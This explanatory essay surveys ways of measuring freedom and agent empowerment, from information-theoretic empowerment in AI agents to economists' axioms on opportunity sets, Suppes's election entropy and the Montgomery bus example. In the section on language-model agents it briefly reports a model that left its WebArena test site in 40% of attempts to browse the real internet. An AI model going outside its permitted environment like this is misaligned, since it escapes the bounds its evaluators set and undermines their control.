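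They tested the method in Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft, where the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and can choose from 17 actions. Without any reward from the game, the agent gathered materials, made tools, fought off enemies and sometimes built a shelter. It typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without rewards. In a simulated arena with a ball and a four-legged robot, agents trained with Mohamed and Rezende's older method barely moved.

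These results depended partly on the designers' choices. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment only over the agent's inventory, to avoid rewarding it for controlling its own hunger or injuries. In the arena, the robot went to the ball when the output was the ball's position alone, and to the centre when the output covered all 42 variables. One version of the estimator also gave high mutual information for tiny movements with no useful effect, so they judged the agents partly by other measures, such as distance from the ball. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) also uses an indirect check, for an estimator trained on recorded data. It tests whether the estimates are higher near the middle of a maze than in the dead ends, since nobody can calculate the true value over all policies in a continuous world.

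Language-model agents, which read text and act by writing it, raise a further difficulty because different texts can describe the same state. "The agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at x,y=2,1" mean the same thing, but a simple count treats them as two states. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then train one network to predict later observations from the current one, and another to predict them from the current observation and the agent's action. Their estimate is how much knowing the action improves the prediction. It measures effective empowerment because it uses the actions the agents actually took.

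Song and colleagues tested their estimates in text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Rewording the observations hardly affected the estimates but badly distorted direct counts. Because these games are small, they could also compute the channel capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. As they added obstacles or discs, the agents fell further below this capacity, which means they used less of the control that the game offered.

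Song and colleagues also asked whether empowerment could replace tests of ability. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, they found that among four models, those with higher empowerment estimates tended to earn higher rewards on three of the four sites, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relation, and the correlation across all four sites was only 0.39. One model scored well on a copy of Reddit partly because it left the test site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet.

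A customer-service test produced a clearer failure. All the models solved very few of its retail tasks, but the smaller models received higher empowerment estimates than the larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands, each of which returned a different error message. As measured by mutual information, these commands had real influence over what appeared on the screen.

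## When do empowerment and counting give the same ranking?

Empowerment and the cardinality ranking both favor situations with more distinct outcomes, regardless of what those outcomes are. When every action has one certain outcome, they always rank situations the same way.

### Sure outcomes

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) prove in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that if each action has a certain outcome, an agent that can reach N different end states has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. In that case, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the end state, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the end state. That entropy is highest when all the reachable end states are equally likely, and the agent can always make them so by choosing its actions with suitable probabilities.

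N counts end states, which may be fewer than the action sequences. Suppose a person on a staircase moves twice, each time one step up or down. There are four sequences but only three end positions, because up-then-down and down-then-up both lead back to the start. If the person picks all four sequences equally often, they end at the start half of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. The three positions are equally likely if the person picks each of the two sequences that lead back with probability 1/6 and each of the others with probability 1/3. This gives the maximum, log₂ 3 or 1.58 bits. Mohamed and Rezende show that this holds in general, so extra routes to the same state add nothing.

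In such a world, a list of the reachable states is enough, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is unnecessary. Even a random sample of action sequences may be enough if there are far fewer states than sequences, since the sample only has to reach each state once, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out.

The scores in Klyubin and colleagues' maze of 100 cells are counts of this kind. The agent can choose among 3,125 sequences of five actions, which lead to 11 different cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. Salge and colleagues give the corresponding scores as 3.46 and 5.52 bits. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and counting also ranks them equally.

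The reachable end states form what economists call the opportunity set. Empowerment ranks these sets by size, so it satisfies all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms.

The match also holds for the version of empowerment that records every state along the way, but the options are then whole trajectories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in a deterministic world their version equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable trajectories. Counting trajectories instead of end states can reverse a ranking. For example, one box might offer two lamps at each of two presses, while on another the first press does nothing and the second offers three lamps. The first box has two end states and four trajectories, and the second has three of each, so the second ranks higher by end states but lower by trajectories.

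### What the logarithm changes

Taking logarithms never changes a ranking, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. It does change the distances between scores. The second option adds 1 bit, the third 0.58 bits and the hundredth about 0.01 bits.

The scores of independent choices add up. A guest who picks one of four main courses and one of eight desserts can put together 32 different meals, which score 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Heitzig and Potham make this kind of additivity an axiom for individual power, their measure based on attainable goals. They prove that this axiom and their other axioms together force the measure to be logarithmic. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of individual power, so this measure also agrees with counting in this simple case.

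The distances between scores matter when an agent averages them, as it does to pick the action with the highest expected empowerment. Suppose one corridor leads to a room with four exits, while another leads with equal probability to a room with one exit or a room with nine. The second corridor offers more exits on average, 5 against 4. But it gives less empowerment on average, 1.58 bits (the mean of 0 and 3.17) against 2. An agent that maximises expected empowerment therefore takes the first corridor, while one that maximises the expected number of exits takes the second.

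Adding scores across people has a similar effect. If two people have five options each, the total is 10 options, or 4.64 bits. If one has a single option and the other has twelve, the number of options rises to 13 but the number of bits falls to 3.58. Adding bits therefore tends to favour an equal distribution, even though equality appears in neither the axioms of counting nor the definition of empowerment.

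This protection is limited. A person who goes from two options to one loses 1 bit, but the total still rises if someone else goes from 50 options to 200. Heitzig and Potham consider this too weak, and combine the individual powers I of several people into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone, and the positive number ξ sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. If ξ is 1 and everyone is certain to attain their goals, a person with n goals to choose from contributes 1/n to the sum. Two people with two goals each give ½ + ½ = 1, so P = 0. If one of them drops to a single goal, the sum exceeds 1 however many goals the other gains, and P falls below zero. With ξ = 3, if one person loses their last bit, gains of any size to up to seven other people, each starting from 1 bit, cannot make up for the loss.

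Measures of inequality also depend on the scale. Barberà and colleagues describe a measure by Laurence Kranich that takes the difference between two people's numbers of options. By that measure, people with one and two options are as unequal as people with 101 and 102. On a logarithmic scale, the first gap is 1 bit and the second is about 0.014 bits, because a difference between logarithms depends on the ratio of the counts.

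Pattanaik and Xu's axioms determine only an order, so they don't justify choosing one scale over the other. A designer who averages or adds scores therefore needs a separate argument for using bits. Raising 2 to the power of a score in bits converts it back into a count, an effective number of options like the effective number of outcomes that Jung and colleagues report. With two actions, this number is 1 if both have the same result, 2 if their results are entirely different, and in between if the results partly overlap. For the box whose buttons light the intended lamp nine times in ten, it is 1.44.

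### The three axioms when outcomes are uncertain

An action with an uncertain outcome is a lottery, which gives each outcome a probability. We now define an opportunity set as a set of such actions and rank these sets by channel capacity, with higher capacity meaning more freedom. The definition of capacity lets us derive which of the three axioms this ranking satisfies.

Empowerment satisfies indifference between no-choice situations. When only one action is available, we already know which action the agent will take, so learning it reduces no uncertainty. The capacity is therefore zero, whether the action has a certain outcome or leads to one of a hundred outcomes at random.

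Strict monotonicity holds if we treat actions with identical lotteries as one option. When two lotteries differ, at least one outcome is more likely under one action than under the other, so we learn something about the action from seeing the outcome. The gain may be tiny. Two buttons that light the left lamp 50% and 51% of the time, and the right lamp otherwise, have a capacity of less than 0.0001 bits. If we count buttons instead of lotteries, the axiom fails, because a duplicate button adds no capacity.

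Empowerment violates independence, because adding the same option to two equally ranked sets can make one rank higher. Suppose Ann has two buttons that reliably light lamps 1 and 2, and Ben has two that reliably light lamps 3 and 4. Each has 1 bit of empowerment. If both get a third button that lights lamp 1 or lamp 2 with equal probability, Ben's empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because no two of his buttons can light the same lamp and the lamp therefore always reveals which button he pressed. Ann can still light only two lamps, so her empowerment cannot rise above 1 bit, the maximum entropy of two outcomes.

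Ben can also start with less empowerment than Ann and end with more. Suppose each of his first two buttons lights its intended lamp nine times in ten and the other button's lamp one time in ten. He then starts with 0.53 bits, or 1.44 effective options. The coin-flip button shares no lamp with the first two, and effective numbers add when buttons share no lamps, so he ends with 2.44 effective options, or 1.29 bits.

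| Original buttons | Capacity before (bits) | Capacity with the coin-flip button (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: lamps 1 and 2, reliable | 1 | 1 |
| Ben: lamps 3 and 4, reliable | 1 | 1.58 |
| Ben: lamps 3 and 4, right nine times in ten | 0.53 | 1.29 |

In the last row, adding the same button to both sets reverses their order, and removing it reverses the order again. This violates both halves of independence, including the half about adding an option, which Foster considered beyond dispute.

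Ann's case gives a good reason to disagree with him. She could already toss her own coin to choose between buttons 1 and 2, so the new button lets her do nothing new, while it gives Ben access to two more lamps. Pattanaik and Xu doubted independence because it ignores how much a new option resembles the old ones, and channel capacity accounts for one kind of resemblance.

That defence does not cover every case. Carla has three buttons, each of which lights its own lamp 80% of the time and each of the other two lamps 10% of the time. Her capacity is 0.66 bits. She then gets a fourth button, which lights lamp 1 or lamp 2 with equal probability and never lights lamp 3. No mixture of her old buttons could rule out lamp 3, so the fourth button lets her do something new, but her capacity is still 0.66 bits.

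A geometric picture explains both results. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues treat each distribution over future states as a point and show that empowerment measures the radius of the region an agent can reach. An action's distance from the centre of this region is the quantity d(a) in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and a new action raises empowerment only if this distance exceeds the current radius. Neither Ann's coin flip nor Carla's fourth button does so, because the coin flip lies at the centre of Ann's region and the button lies 0.58 bits from the centre of Carla's, which has a radius of 0.66 bits. Carla might still value the button highly if, for example, lamp 3 were a fire alarm.

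Adding an action never lowers capacity, because the agent can leave it unused. Empowerment therefore satisfies the weaker monotonicity axiom that Foster thought few people would reject, even in cases like Carla's, where a new action adds nothing.

### What makes the rankings differ

Empowerment and counting give the same ranking whenever no two actions share a possible outcome, because capacity is then log₂ of the number of actions, however noisy each action is. Suppose one button lights a random lamp from 1 to 50 and another lights a random lamp from 51 to 100. The lamp always shows which button was pressed, so the capacity is 1 bit, the same as for two perfectly reliable buttons. The rankings can differ only when the outcomes of different actions overlap. Partial overlap requires noise, since two actions with certain outcomes are either duplicates or have no outcome in common.

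Economists have also ranked opportunity sets with uncertain options, but their rules treat uncertainty differently. Walter Bossert's *Opportunity sets and uncertain consequences* (2000) lists the possible consequences of each item on a menu, without giving them probabilities. One of its rankings uses the total number of possible consequences minus the number of items. This figure is zero for every menu of distinct, sure options, however many there are, so it is a poor measure of how much choice a person has. Naeve and Naeve-Steinweg (2002), in *Lexicographic measurement of the information contained in opportunity sets*, describe such rankings as comparing the information that menus contain. Their own rule compares lists of the number of consequences for each item. With reliable buttons and the coin flip, both Ann and Ben have the list 1, 1, 2, so the rule ranks them equally.

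In *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005) stay closer to option counting. They divide options into known and unknown, according to whether the person knows their relevant features. One of their rules counts only the known options, and another subtracts the number of unknown options from that count. Under the second rule, a shopper who knows three brands of coffee loses freedom when the shop adds an unfamiliar fourth, whereas a new action can never reduce empowerment. They also keep a form of independence, under which adding one option of the same kind to each of two sets preserves their order. Their rules therefore leave Ann and Ben tied when each gains the coin flip, whether we class it as known or unknown, whereas capacity reflects the overlap between Ann's new button and her old ones.

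This agreement between the two measures does not depend on the value of the outcomes. Replacing one outcome with another leaves capacity unchanged as long as the outcomes remain distinct. Ann has 1 bit if lamp 1 brings her a job offer and lamp 2 a prison sentence, and she still has 1 bit if the lamps bring two different job offers.

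## Should a measure use what people could choose or what they do choose?

Ann has 1 bit of empowerment when one of her buttons brings a job offer and the other a prison sentence, but only because empowerment is calculated as a maximum, which here assumes that she presses each button half of the time. Almost nobody in her position would press the second button, so the mutual information calculated from what people like Ann actually do would be close to zero. The researchers who brought information theory into the measurement of freedom used actual behaviour, and they began nine years before Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment.

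### The entropy of actual choices

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed measuring the freedom that a set of options offers by the entropy of people's choices from it, using the proportion of people who choose each option as its probability. An option that nobody chooses adds nothing to this measure. If people choose all the options within each set equally often, the measure ranks sets by their number of options.

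By this measure, the freest American presidential elections between 1824 and 1992 were those of 1860 and 1912, when at least four candidates won a sizeable share of the popular vote. Both had an entropy of 1.87 bits. The least free was Lyndon Johnson's defeat of Barry Goldwater in 1964, at 0.98 bits.

Suppes took from Kant the idea that free people act autonomously, and he regarded some unpredictability as the surest sign of autonomy. He also distrusted procedures that permit dissent but rarely produce it. In 1987 he had proposed an axiom that any additional option increases a person's freedom, and critics had objected that an option might be available only formally. Votes and purchases show which options people take, and there are good data on them, but the pressures on voters before an election are hard to measure.

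A fair and open campaign can still end in a landslide, and a result of 90% to 10% has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, however freely the voters decided. Suppes concedes that this objection has some force, but he expects that a close study of the campaign would usually lead to the same judgment as the result. He also denies that more freedom is always better, since a vote split evenly among a great many parties would have a very high entropy and might make a country ungovernable.

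For repeated choices, Suppes uses the entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next choice once we know the earlier ones. Suppose three sellers each have a third of a market. The entropy of the market shares is 1.58 bits. If each buyer returns to the same seller 80% of the time and goes to each of the others 10% of the time, the entropy rate is 0.92 bits. If nobody ever switches, the entropy rate is zero, although the market shares are the same.

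Suppes estimated an entropy rate of 1.85 bits from an experiment in which 264 people repeatedly chose among eight soft drinks, and 1.84 bits for American car buyers choosing among three domestic manufacturers and foreign cars as a group. He concluded that the two markets were about equally free. His argument relies on a theorem that if two sequences of independent random choices have the same entropy rate, we can match the events in one with equally probable events in the other. The theorem shows that entropy is a good measure of uncertainty, but it gives no reason to equate uncertainty with freedom.

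*Measuring Consumer Freedom* (Chen, Rommeswinkel and colleagues, 2021) places Suppes's measure in a family of entropies that differ in how much weight they give to rarely chosen options. Suppose 90% of a café's customers order tea, 9% coffee and 1% juice. The measure at one end of the family gives equal weight to every drink that anybody orders, so the café offers three options, or 1.58 bits. Suppes's measure gives 0.52 bits, or 1.43 effective options. The measure at the other end uses only the share of the most popular drink and gives 0.15 bits. Adding a fourth drink that nobody orders would not change any of these results.

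Chen and colleagues applied the idea to the shopping records of American households from 2004 to 2017, measuring the entropy of how households divided their spending among products. The entropy was roughly constant until 2009 and then rose by about 0.32 bits, equivalent to an increase from 80,000 to 100,000 equally popular products. Rich and poor households chose from a similarly wide range, but a household's income partly predicted what it bought. For two-person households, Chen and colleagues put the resulting loss of freedom at about two thirds of the gain over the whole period.

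### Why nobody has a fixed opportunity set

All these measures assume that a person's own choice determines what they get, but this often depends on other people too. Suppose two neighbours both want the only parking space on their street, so each can have it only if the other leaves it free. If we put the space in both opportunity sets, we credit them with options they cannot both use, but if we leave it out of both, we fail to count an option that somebody uses every night.

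Pattanaik raised this problem in 1994 in *Some Non-welfaristic Issues in Welfare Economics*. According to Rommeswinkel, Pattanaik showed that it arises even in a simple economy where people exchange goods. What people can afford depends on prices, and prices depend on what everyone wants to buy, including the person whose freedom we are measuring. Pattanaik concluded that the problem has no satisfactory solution for measures based on opportunity sets.

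Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, proposes ranking game forms instead of opportunity sets. A game form specifies which outcome follows from each combination of several people's actions, but leaves out their preferences. He objects to keeping opportunity sets and describing the options more fully, for example as "parking while the neighbour stays away", because a person would then seem able to choose the neighbour's actions too.

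Bervoets gives the example of a man who walks in a forest every weekend. A new law then allows his neighbours to hunt there. The law takes away none of his options, but he may now stay at home for fear of being shot. Giving some people more options can also help others. If a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too, their patients may live longer and better lives.

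Bervoets studies two rules for ranking game forms. One ranks them by the best outcome that could occur for the person, and the other by the best outcome the person can guarantee whatever the others do. Both rules depend on the person's own preferences but not on anyone else's. Bervoets argues that if everybody's options stay the same, a change in other people's preferences should not alter how free the person is.

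This is hard to accept in the walker's case. He may lose freedom under the rule of guaranteed outcomes as soon as the law permits hunting, even if none of his neighbours wants to hunt, while under the rule of best outcomes he loses none even if they hunt every weekend, because a peaceful walk is still possible in principle. To know how much freedom he has lost, we need to know how likely the neighbours are to be in the forest.

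### Rommeswinkel's six axioms

Rommeswinkel therefore adds behaviour to the rules. He calls the combination a process, which consists of a game form and the probability that each player adopts each strategy. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation that may arise. A policy maker has to rank processes without knowing anyone's utility or who will occupy which role. Rommeswinkel requires the ranking to satisfy six axioms:

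- Rationality: the policy maker can compare any two processes, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Continuity: a tiny change in how people behave never makes a process jump in the ranking.
- Outcome equivalence: a process matters only through the outcome probabilities that each player's strategies produce and how often players use those strategies.
- Lottery independence: where chance decides everything, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes their order.
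- Strategy independence: if the policy maker learns that chance settled one of a player's choices, the effect on the ranking does not depend on the player's other choices. For example, the importance of learning that genes determine whether people smoke does not depend on whether genes also determine who dislikes bitter vegetables.
- Subprocess monotonicity: improving one part of a game improves the whole, provided that the outcomes in that part do not also occur elsewhere in the game.

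The last axiom needs its proviso. Suppose a passenger can either sit or stand, and the policy maker is indifferent between making everyone sit and making everyone stand. Without the proviso, we could replace "sit" with "stand" and rank the new choice equally with the old one, although the passenger could now only stand. Similarly, unrestricted independence failed for channel capacity because Ann's new button led only to lamps she could already light.

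Rommeswinkel proves that, if enough outcomes matter to the ranking, it satisfies the axioms exactly when the policy maker evaluates each player i by

Uᵢ = average of vᵢ(x) + dᵢ × I(Sᵢ; Xᵢ)

and adds up the results. Here vᵢ(x) is the value that the policy maker places on outcome x for that player. The mutual information I measures how much the player's strategy Sᵢ reveals about the player's outcome Xᵢ, and Rommeswinkel interprets it as freedom. The number dᵢ is the weight that freedom receives.

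Mutual information appears because we can divide one choice into stages in different ways. Suppose a person picks tea half of the time, and coffee and juice a quarter of the time each. We can first ask whether they picked tea, which gives 1 bit, and if not, whether they picked coffee or juice, which adds ½ × 1 bit on average. Or we can first ask about coffee, which gives 0.81 + ¾ × 0.92 bits in total. Both totals are 1.5 bits. The axioms require such totals to agree, and the proof uses the fact that only a multiple of entropy makes them agree, apart from terms that belong in vᵢ.

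The theorem allows dᵢ to be zero or negative, so a policy maker who is indifferent to choice or dislikes it can satisfy all six axioms. The theorem therefore doesn't show that freedom is valuable.

If we also assume indifference between no-choice situations, the values vᵢ(x) become equal and only the freedom terms affect the ranking. If only one player has any influence and each of that player's strategies leads to one outcome with certainty, the freedom term equals Suppes's entropy. Rommeswinkel's measure then agrees with counting if the player reaches every outcome in the set equally often.

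### The Montgomery bus

Rommeswinkel applies the measure to the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A Black passenger can walk to work or wait for the bus, and the driver can stop or drive past. If she boards, the driver may later ask her to give up her seat to a white passenger. She can yield and stand for the rest of the ride, or refuse. If she refuses, the driver can let her stay seated, as the law required, or call the police, in which case she is arrested and loses her job.

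On 1 December 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat, and the driver called the police. She could also have given it up, so a count of options gives her at least two. Rommeswinkel thinks this count misses how little freedom passengers in her position had, since only a handful of women ever dared to refuse.

He argues that we cannot determine from the rules alone how much freedom the bus offered. If we include only lawful actions, we leave out what the drivers actually did, and passengers appear free to keep their seats. If we include every possible action, we have to include the passenger building her own vehicle. With outcome equivalence, we don't need to list which actions to include, because an action that nobody takes makes no difference.

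To see what the measure does, we can put invented numbers into it. Consider only passengers whom the driver has asked to stand, and suppose that every Black passenger who refuses is arrested and every white passenger who refuses keeps the seat. Each action then has a certain outcome, so within each group the mutual information is the entropy of the passengers' choices:

| Passengers | Possible outcomes | Share choosing the rarer outcome | Mutual information (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
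|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | sit or stand | 10% stand | 0.47 | 1 |
| Black | stand or be arrested | 0.1% are arrested | 0.01 | 1 |
| Black, with more refusals | stand or be arrested | 10% are arrested | 0.47 | 1 |
| White, with nobody giving way | sit or stand | 0% stand | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows support Rommeswinkel. Observed behaviour shows a large difference between the groups, but capacity is 1 bit for both because a passenger of either race can bring about two distinct outcomes.

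Race also reduces the freedom that the role of passenger offers. If half of the passengers are Black and the groups behave as in the first two rows, the two groups' scores average 0.24 bits. Rommeswinkel's formula for the whole role gives only 0.10 bits, because it treats a passenger's race as a matter of chance and deducts its effect on the outcome. If race played no part and everyone behaved like the white passengers in the first row, the role would score 0.47 bits.

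The third row is a problem for the measure because the women's measured freedom equals that of the white passengers in the first row, even though the drivers and the penalty are the same as in the second row. The score is higher than in the second row only because more women accept arrest. Rommeswinkel notes that the score for the role rises with the share of Black passengers who refuse, as long as that share is small. With one in ten refusing, it rises from 0.10 to 0.32 bits. The mutual information reflects a penalty only to the extent that the penalty deters people. The values vᵢ(x) have to account for the harm of being arrested, since the freedom term is neutral between outcomes.

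### Firm tastes and unusable options

Rommeswinkel's freedom term corresponds to effective empowerment, which uses the distribution that people's behaviour produces, rather than to potential empowerment, which uses the most favourable distribution. Both kinds of empowerment take other people's behaviour as it is.

The last row of the table shows the problem with using observed behaviour. White passengers who always keep their seats score zero even though they get exactly what they want, and Black passengers who never dared to refuse would also score zero. The measure cannot distinguish someone who never takes an option out of fear from someone who never takes it because they don't want it. Historians can tell us which explanation is right in Montgomery, but the formula does not include their evidence.

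Suppes accepts a similar result for markets, where he considers people who shop around freer than customers loyal to one brand. This would mean that someone who has tried every tea in the shop and now always buys their favorite has lost freedom by learning what they like.

Rommeswinkel can partly avoid this because he measures the freedom of a role, not of a particular person. If different people in the role have different tastes, it doesn't matter that each of them is predictable. The difficulty returns when they all agree. In the longer version of his paper, Rommeswinkel answers Pattanaik with a model of an economy in which people decide how much to work and consume. Their freedom to choose combinations of work and consumption is

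F = ½ ln [1 + σₐ² / ((1 − η)² σ_q²)]

σₐ² measures how much tastes vary between people, and σ_q² measures how unpredictable the quality of goods is. η, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly additional consumption loses its appeal. The formula uses natural logarithms, so we divide the result by ln 2 to get bits. If σₐ equals (1 − η)σ_q, freedom is 0.5 bits.

In the model, product standards increase freedom because they make quality more predictable and so give people more control over what they get, which is a sensible reason to have them. But freedom also falls to zero if everyone has the same tastes, even if shops, wages and laws stay the same. Rommeswinkel finds it intuitive that more varied tastes increase freedom, although someone who thinks of freedom as what a person is able to do has no reason to agree.

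Measuring potential behaviour avoids that result but counts options that people can't use. Suppose only one of 10,000 keypad codes opens a door. The door's capacity is 1 bit, because an agent could enter the right code half of the time and a wrong one otherwise. A person who doesn't know the code and picks one at random has about 0.0015 bits of control over the door. Jung and colleagues were right to prefer the maximum for their agent with one unusual action among 100, since that agent knew what its actions did. The maximum is misleading when a person lacks that knowledge or is too afraid to use an option.

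### Changing one person's preferences at a time

Theorists of voting power have had the same dispute. According to Basteck and Lojkine, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover warned that a measure based on people's actual preferences may record who gets what instead of who can get what. Others argued that power is an ability and must therefore depend on the rules alone.

The menus that Basteck and Lojkine count offer a compromise, because each is found by varying one person's preferences while holding everyone else's fixed. A person's menu can therefore shrink because of other people's preferences, but not because of the person's own firm tastes.

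In a Yes or No election, the average size of a voter's menu is 1 plus the probability that their vote is decisive. In a large election, this average is barely more than 1, even if the votes divide evenly and Suppes's entropy is high. His election figures therefore measure how varied the votes are rather than how much control a single voter has over the result, which is almost none.

The compromise also differs from empowerment in how it treats uncertainty about other people. Suppose three people vote and two of them are each equally likely to vote either way, so the third is decisive half the time. If we calculate capacity separately for each combination of the others' votes and then average, the third voter has 0.5 bits. If we treat the others' votes as noise in a single channel, the third voter's side wins three times in four and the capacity is only 0.19 bits.

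Basteck and Lojkine also give a reason to care about options that a person does not currently want. Suppose that any outcome might be a person's clear favourite. Among the procedures they study, replacing one with another leaves nobody worse off, whatever their preferences, exactly when each person's new menu contains every option on their old one, whatever the others report. People can then still get what they had before, whereas removing an option would hurt anyone whose favourite it was. A designer who does not know what people will want therefore has good reason to keep options that nobody is using today. The result compares menus by inclusion, so it does not justify exchanging one option for two others.

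A person's own menu also leaves out what they can do to others, which matters when an assistant increases one user's empowerment at a bystander's expense. Basteck and Lojkine measure power over others by counting the outcomes that one person's reported preferences can impose on another. In a serial dictatorship, people choose objects in a fixed order. The second person gets their favourite or second favourite, depending on what the first takes. In general, one person can switch another between at most two objects, but the last person never has any choice.

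Under top trading cycles, each person starts with one object and people trade around closed loops. Each person can choose from all the objects for at least some preferences of the others. But for any two people, the others may also have preferences that let one of the two determine, through their own report, which of all the objects the other receives. Basteck and Lojkine prove that, with four or more people, no efficient rule that groups cannot manipulate can give everyone a chance to choose from all the objects while keeping power over others to the minimum.

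Their results cover only procedures in which honest reporting is always best, and they leave open how to allow for other people changing their strategies in response. Their idea can still be applied to the Montgomery bus. Suppose the driver intends to call the police if a Black passenger refuses to stand, and we vary only what the passenger wants. If no passenger could prefer arrest to standing, the Black passenger's menu contains only standing, while a white passenger's contains both sitting and standing. But Parks and a few others did refuse. If we count preferences like theirs as possible, the Black passenger's menu contains standing and arrest, and counting outcomes ranks the two passengers as equally free.

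## Should a measure of freedom ask how good the options are?

Counting rates the two bus passengers as equally free because it gives an arrest as much weight as a seat. Sen objected to this equal weighting in his reply, *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (Sen, 1990), which appeared in the same journal issue as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem.

Foster gives an example based on Sen's. One person can choose among three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another among three that are bad, awful and dismal. Both sets have three members, so the cardinality ranking treats the two people as equally free. If the second person gets a fourth option, also dreadful, the ranking rates that person as freer.

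Sen blamed such results on indifference between no-choice situations. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) reports Sen's counterexample, in which two people are going home. One has to walk normally, as that person would have done anyway, and the other has to hop on one leg. Neither has a choice, but Sen considers the walker freer. For him, the freedom worth measuring is the ability to live in ways that people value and have reason to value. Three dreadful options give a person very little of that ability, and adding a fourth dreadful option hardly increases it.

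### Ranking sets by their best option

The indirect utility ranking takes quality into account because it compares sets only by their best options. It places the wonderful set above the awful one, and adding any number of dreadful options doesn't change that.

Foster shows that four axioms lead to this ranking. Two of them are familiar: adding an option to a one-option set never reduces freedom, and adding the same option to two sets never reverses their order. The other two are new:

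- Extension: one-option sets rank in the order of the person's preferences, so {tea} ranks above {coffee} for someone who prefers tea.
- Composition: if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and at least as much as D, then it offers at least as much as B and D combined.

Extension replaces the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations. Composition is the axiom that counting violates, because {tea} has as many options as {milk} or {juice} but fewer than {milk, juice}.

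To see why, suppose a café offers tea, coffee and juice, and the guest likes tea best. Extension implies that {tea} offers at least as much freedom as either {coffee} or {juice}. Composition then implies that {tea} offers at least as much freedom as all three drinks together. Monotonicity implies the reverse, because the full menu contains tea. The full menu and {tea} therefore tie. Every set ties with its best option in the same way, and extension ranks those best options.

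The ranking of menus depends on who makes the choice. Foster points out that if chance picked from the menu, adding a below-average option would make the menu worse. If a mortal enemy picked, adding options could never make it better. Judging a menu by its best option makes sense only if the person knows which option is best and can take it.

Even then, Sen's point about budget sets still applies, because the ranking implies that the guest loses no freedom when every drink except tea is taken away. It also implies that if a person likes all the options equally, every set offers the same freedom, however many options it contains.

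### Combining quality with quantity

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, studied rankings that respond both to preferences and to freedom of choice. Foster describes three of their rules:

- Quality first: the set with the better best option ranks higher, and the number of options breaks ties.
- Quantity first: the set with more options ranks higher, and the better best option breaks ties.
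- Both required: A offers at least as much freedom as B only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options.

Suppose a person prefers x to y and y to z. There are seven possible sets, and the rules order them as follows, with the most freedom on the left:

| Rule | Order of the seven sets |
|---|---|
| Counting | {x, y, z} > {x, y} = {x, z} = {y, z} > {x} = {y} = {z} |
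| Best option only | {x, y, z} = {x, y} = {x, z} = {x} > {y, z} = {y} > {z} |
| Quality first | {x, y, z} > {x, y} = {x, z} > {x} > {y, z} > {y} > {z} |
| Quantity first | {x, y, z} > {x, y} = {x, z} > {y, z} > {x} > {y} > {z} |
| Both required | The same, except that {x} and {y, z} are unranked |

If freedom is measured by counting options, a choice between a good job and a tolerable job gives as much freedom as a choice between the tolerable job and a jail sentence. Under the best-option rule, a person whom the state assigns to the good job is as free as one who chose it from all three options.

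The three combined rules disagree only about {x} and {y, z}. Quantity first ranks the person who must choose between a tolerable job and jail above the person who has the good job. Quality first avoids this, but it ranks a person assigned to the best job above someone who can choose among fifty jobs that are each slightly worse. Requiring both avoids these mistakes by leaving such pairs unranked. With five options in strict order of preference, it leaves only about 10% of the pairs of sets unranked.

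All three combined rules have two further faults. They rank {x, z} above {x}, which means that adding jail to the good job increases freedom. They also rank {x, y} and {x, z} equally, although the alternative to the good job is another job in the first set and jail in the second, because only the best option's quality affects the ranking.

A ranking that Sen proposed in 1991 corrects the second fault. A offers at least as much freedom as B if we can match every option in B with a different option in A that is at least as good. Equivalently, wherever we draw a line between better and worse options, A must have at least as many options above it as B. A choice between the two jobs now ranks above a choice between the good job and jail. The ranking leaves a few more pairs unranked, about 15% with five options. It satisfies strict monotonicity and full independence, so it violates only one of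 Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms, the one that Sen blamed.

We could also score quality and quantity separately and average the two. Foster measures the quality of a set by counting how many options on the whole list its best option beats or ties with. Suppose Ann has three options and a quality score of 7, while Ben has four options and a quality score of 5. Ann's average is 5 and Ben's is 4.5. If both then get a new option that raises their quality scores to 8, Ann's average rises to 6 and Ben's to 6.5. Adding the same option to both sets has reversed their order.

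### Good enough options

None of these rules can identify a dreadful option, because they use only a preference order. A preference order ranks y below x whether y is a slightly duller job or a prison sentence. Sen's example depends on whether the options are good or bad, which the ranking doesn't show.

Cote therefore separates options that are good enough from options that are not, based on when we hold people responsible for what they do. An option is good enough if a person who could have taken it is always responsible for choosing something else. A pleasant, fully paid holiday in New Zealand is good enough, because a person who could have taken it has no excuse, whatever they did instead. A broken arm is not good enough, since someone who tells a white lie to avoid it has an excuse.

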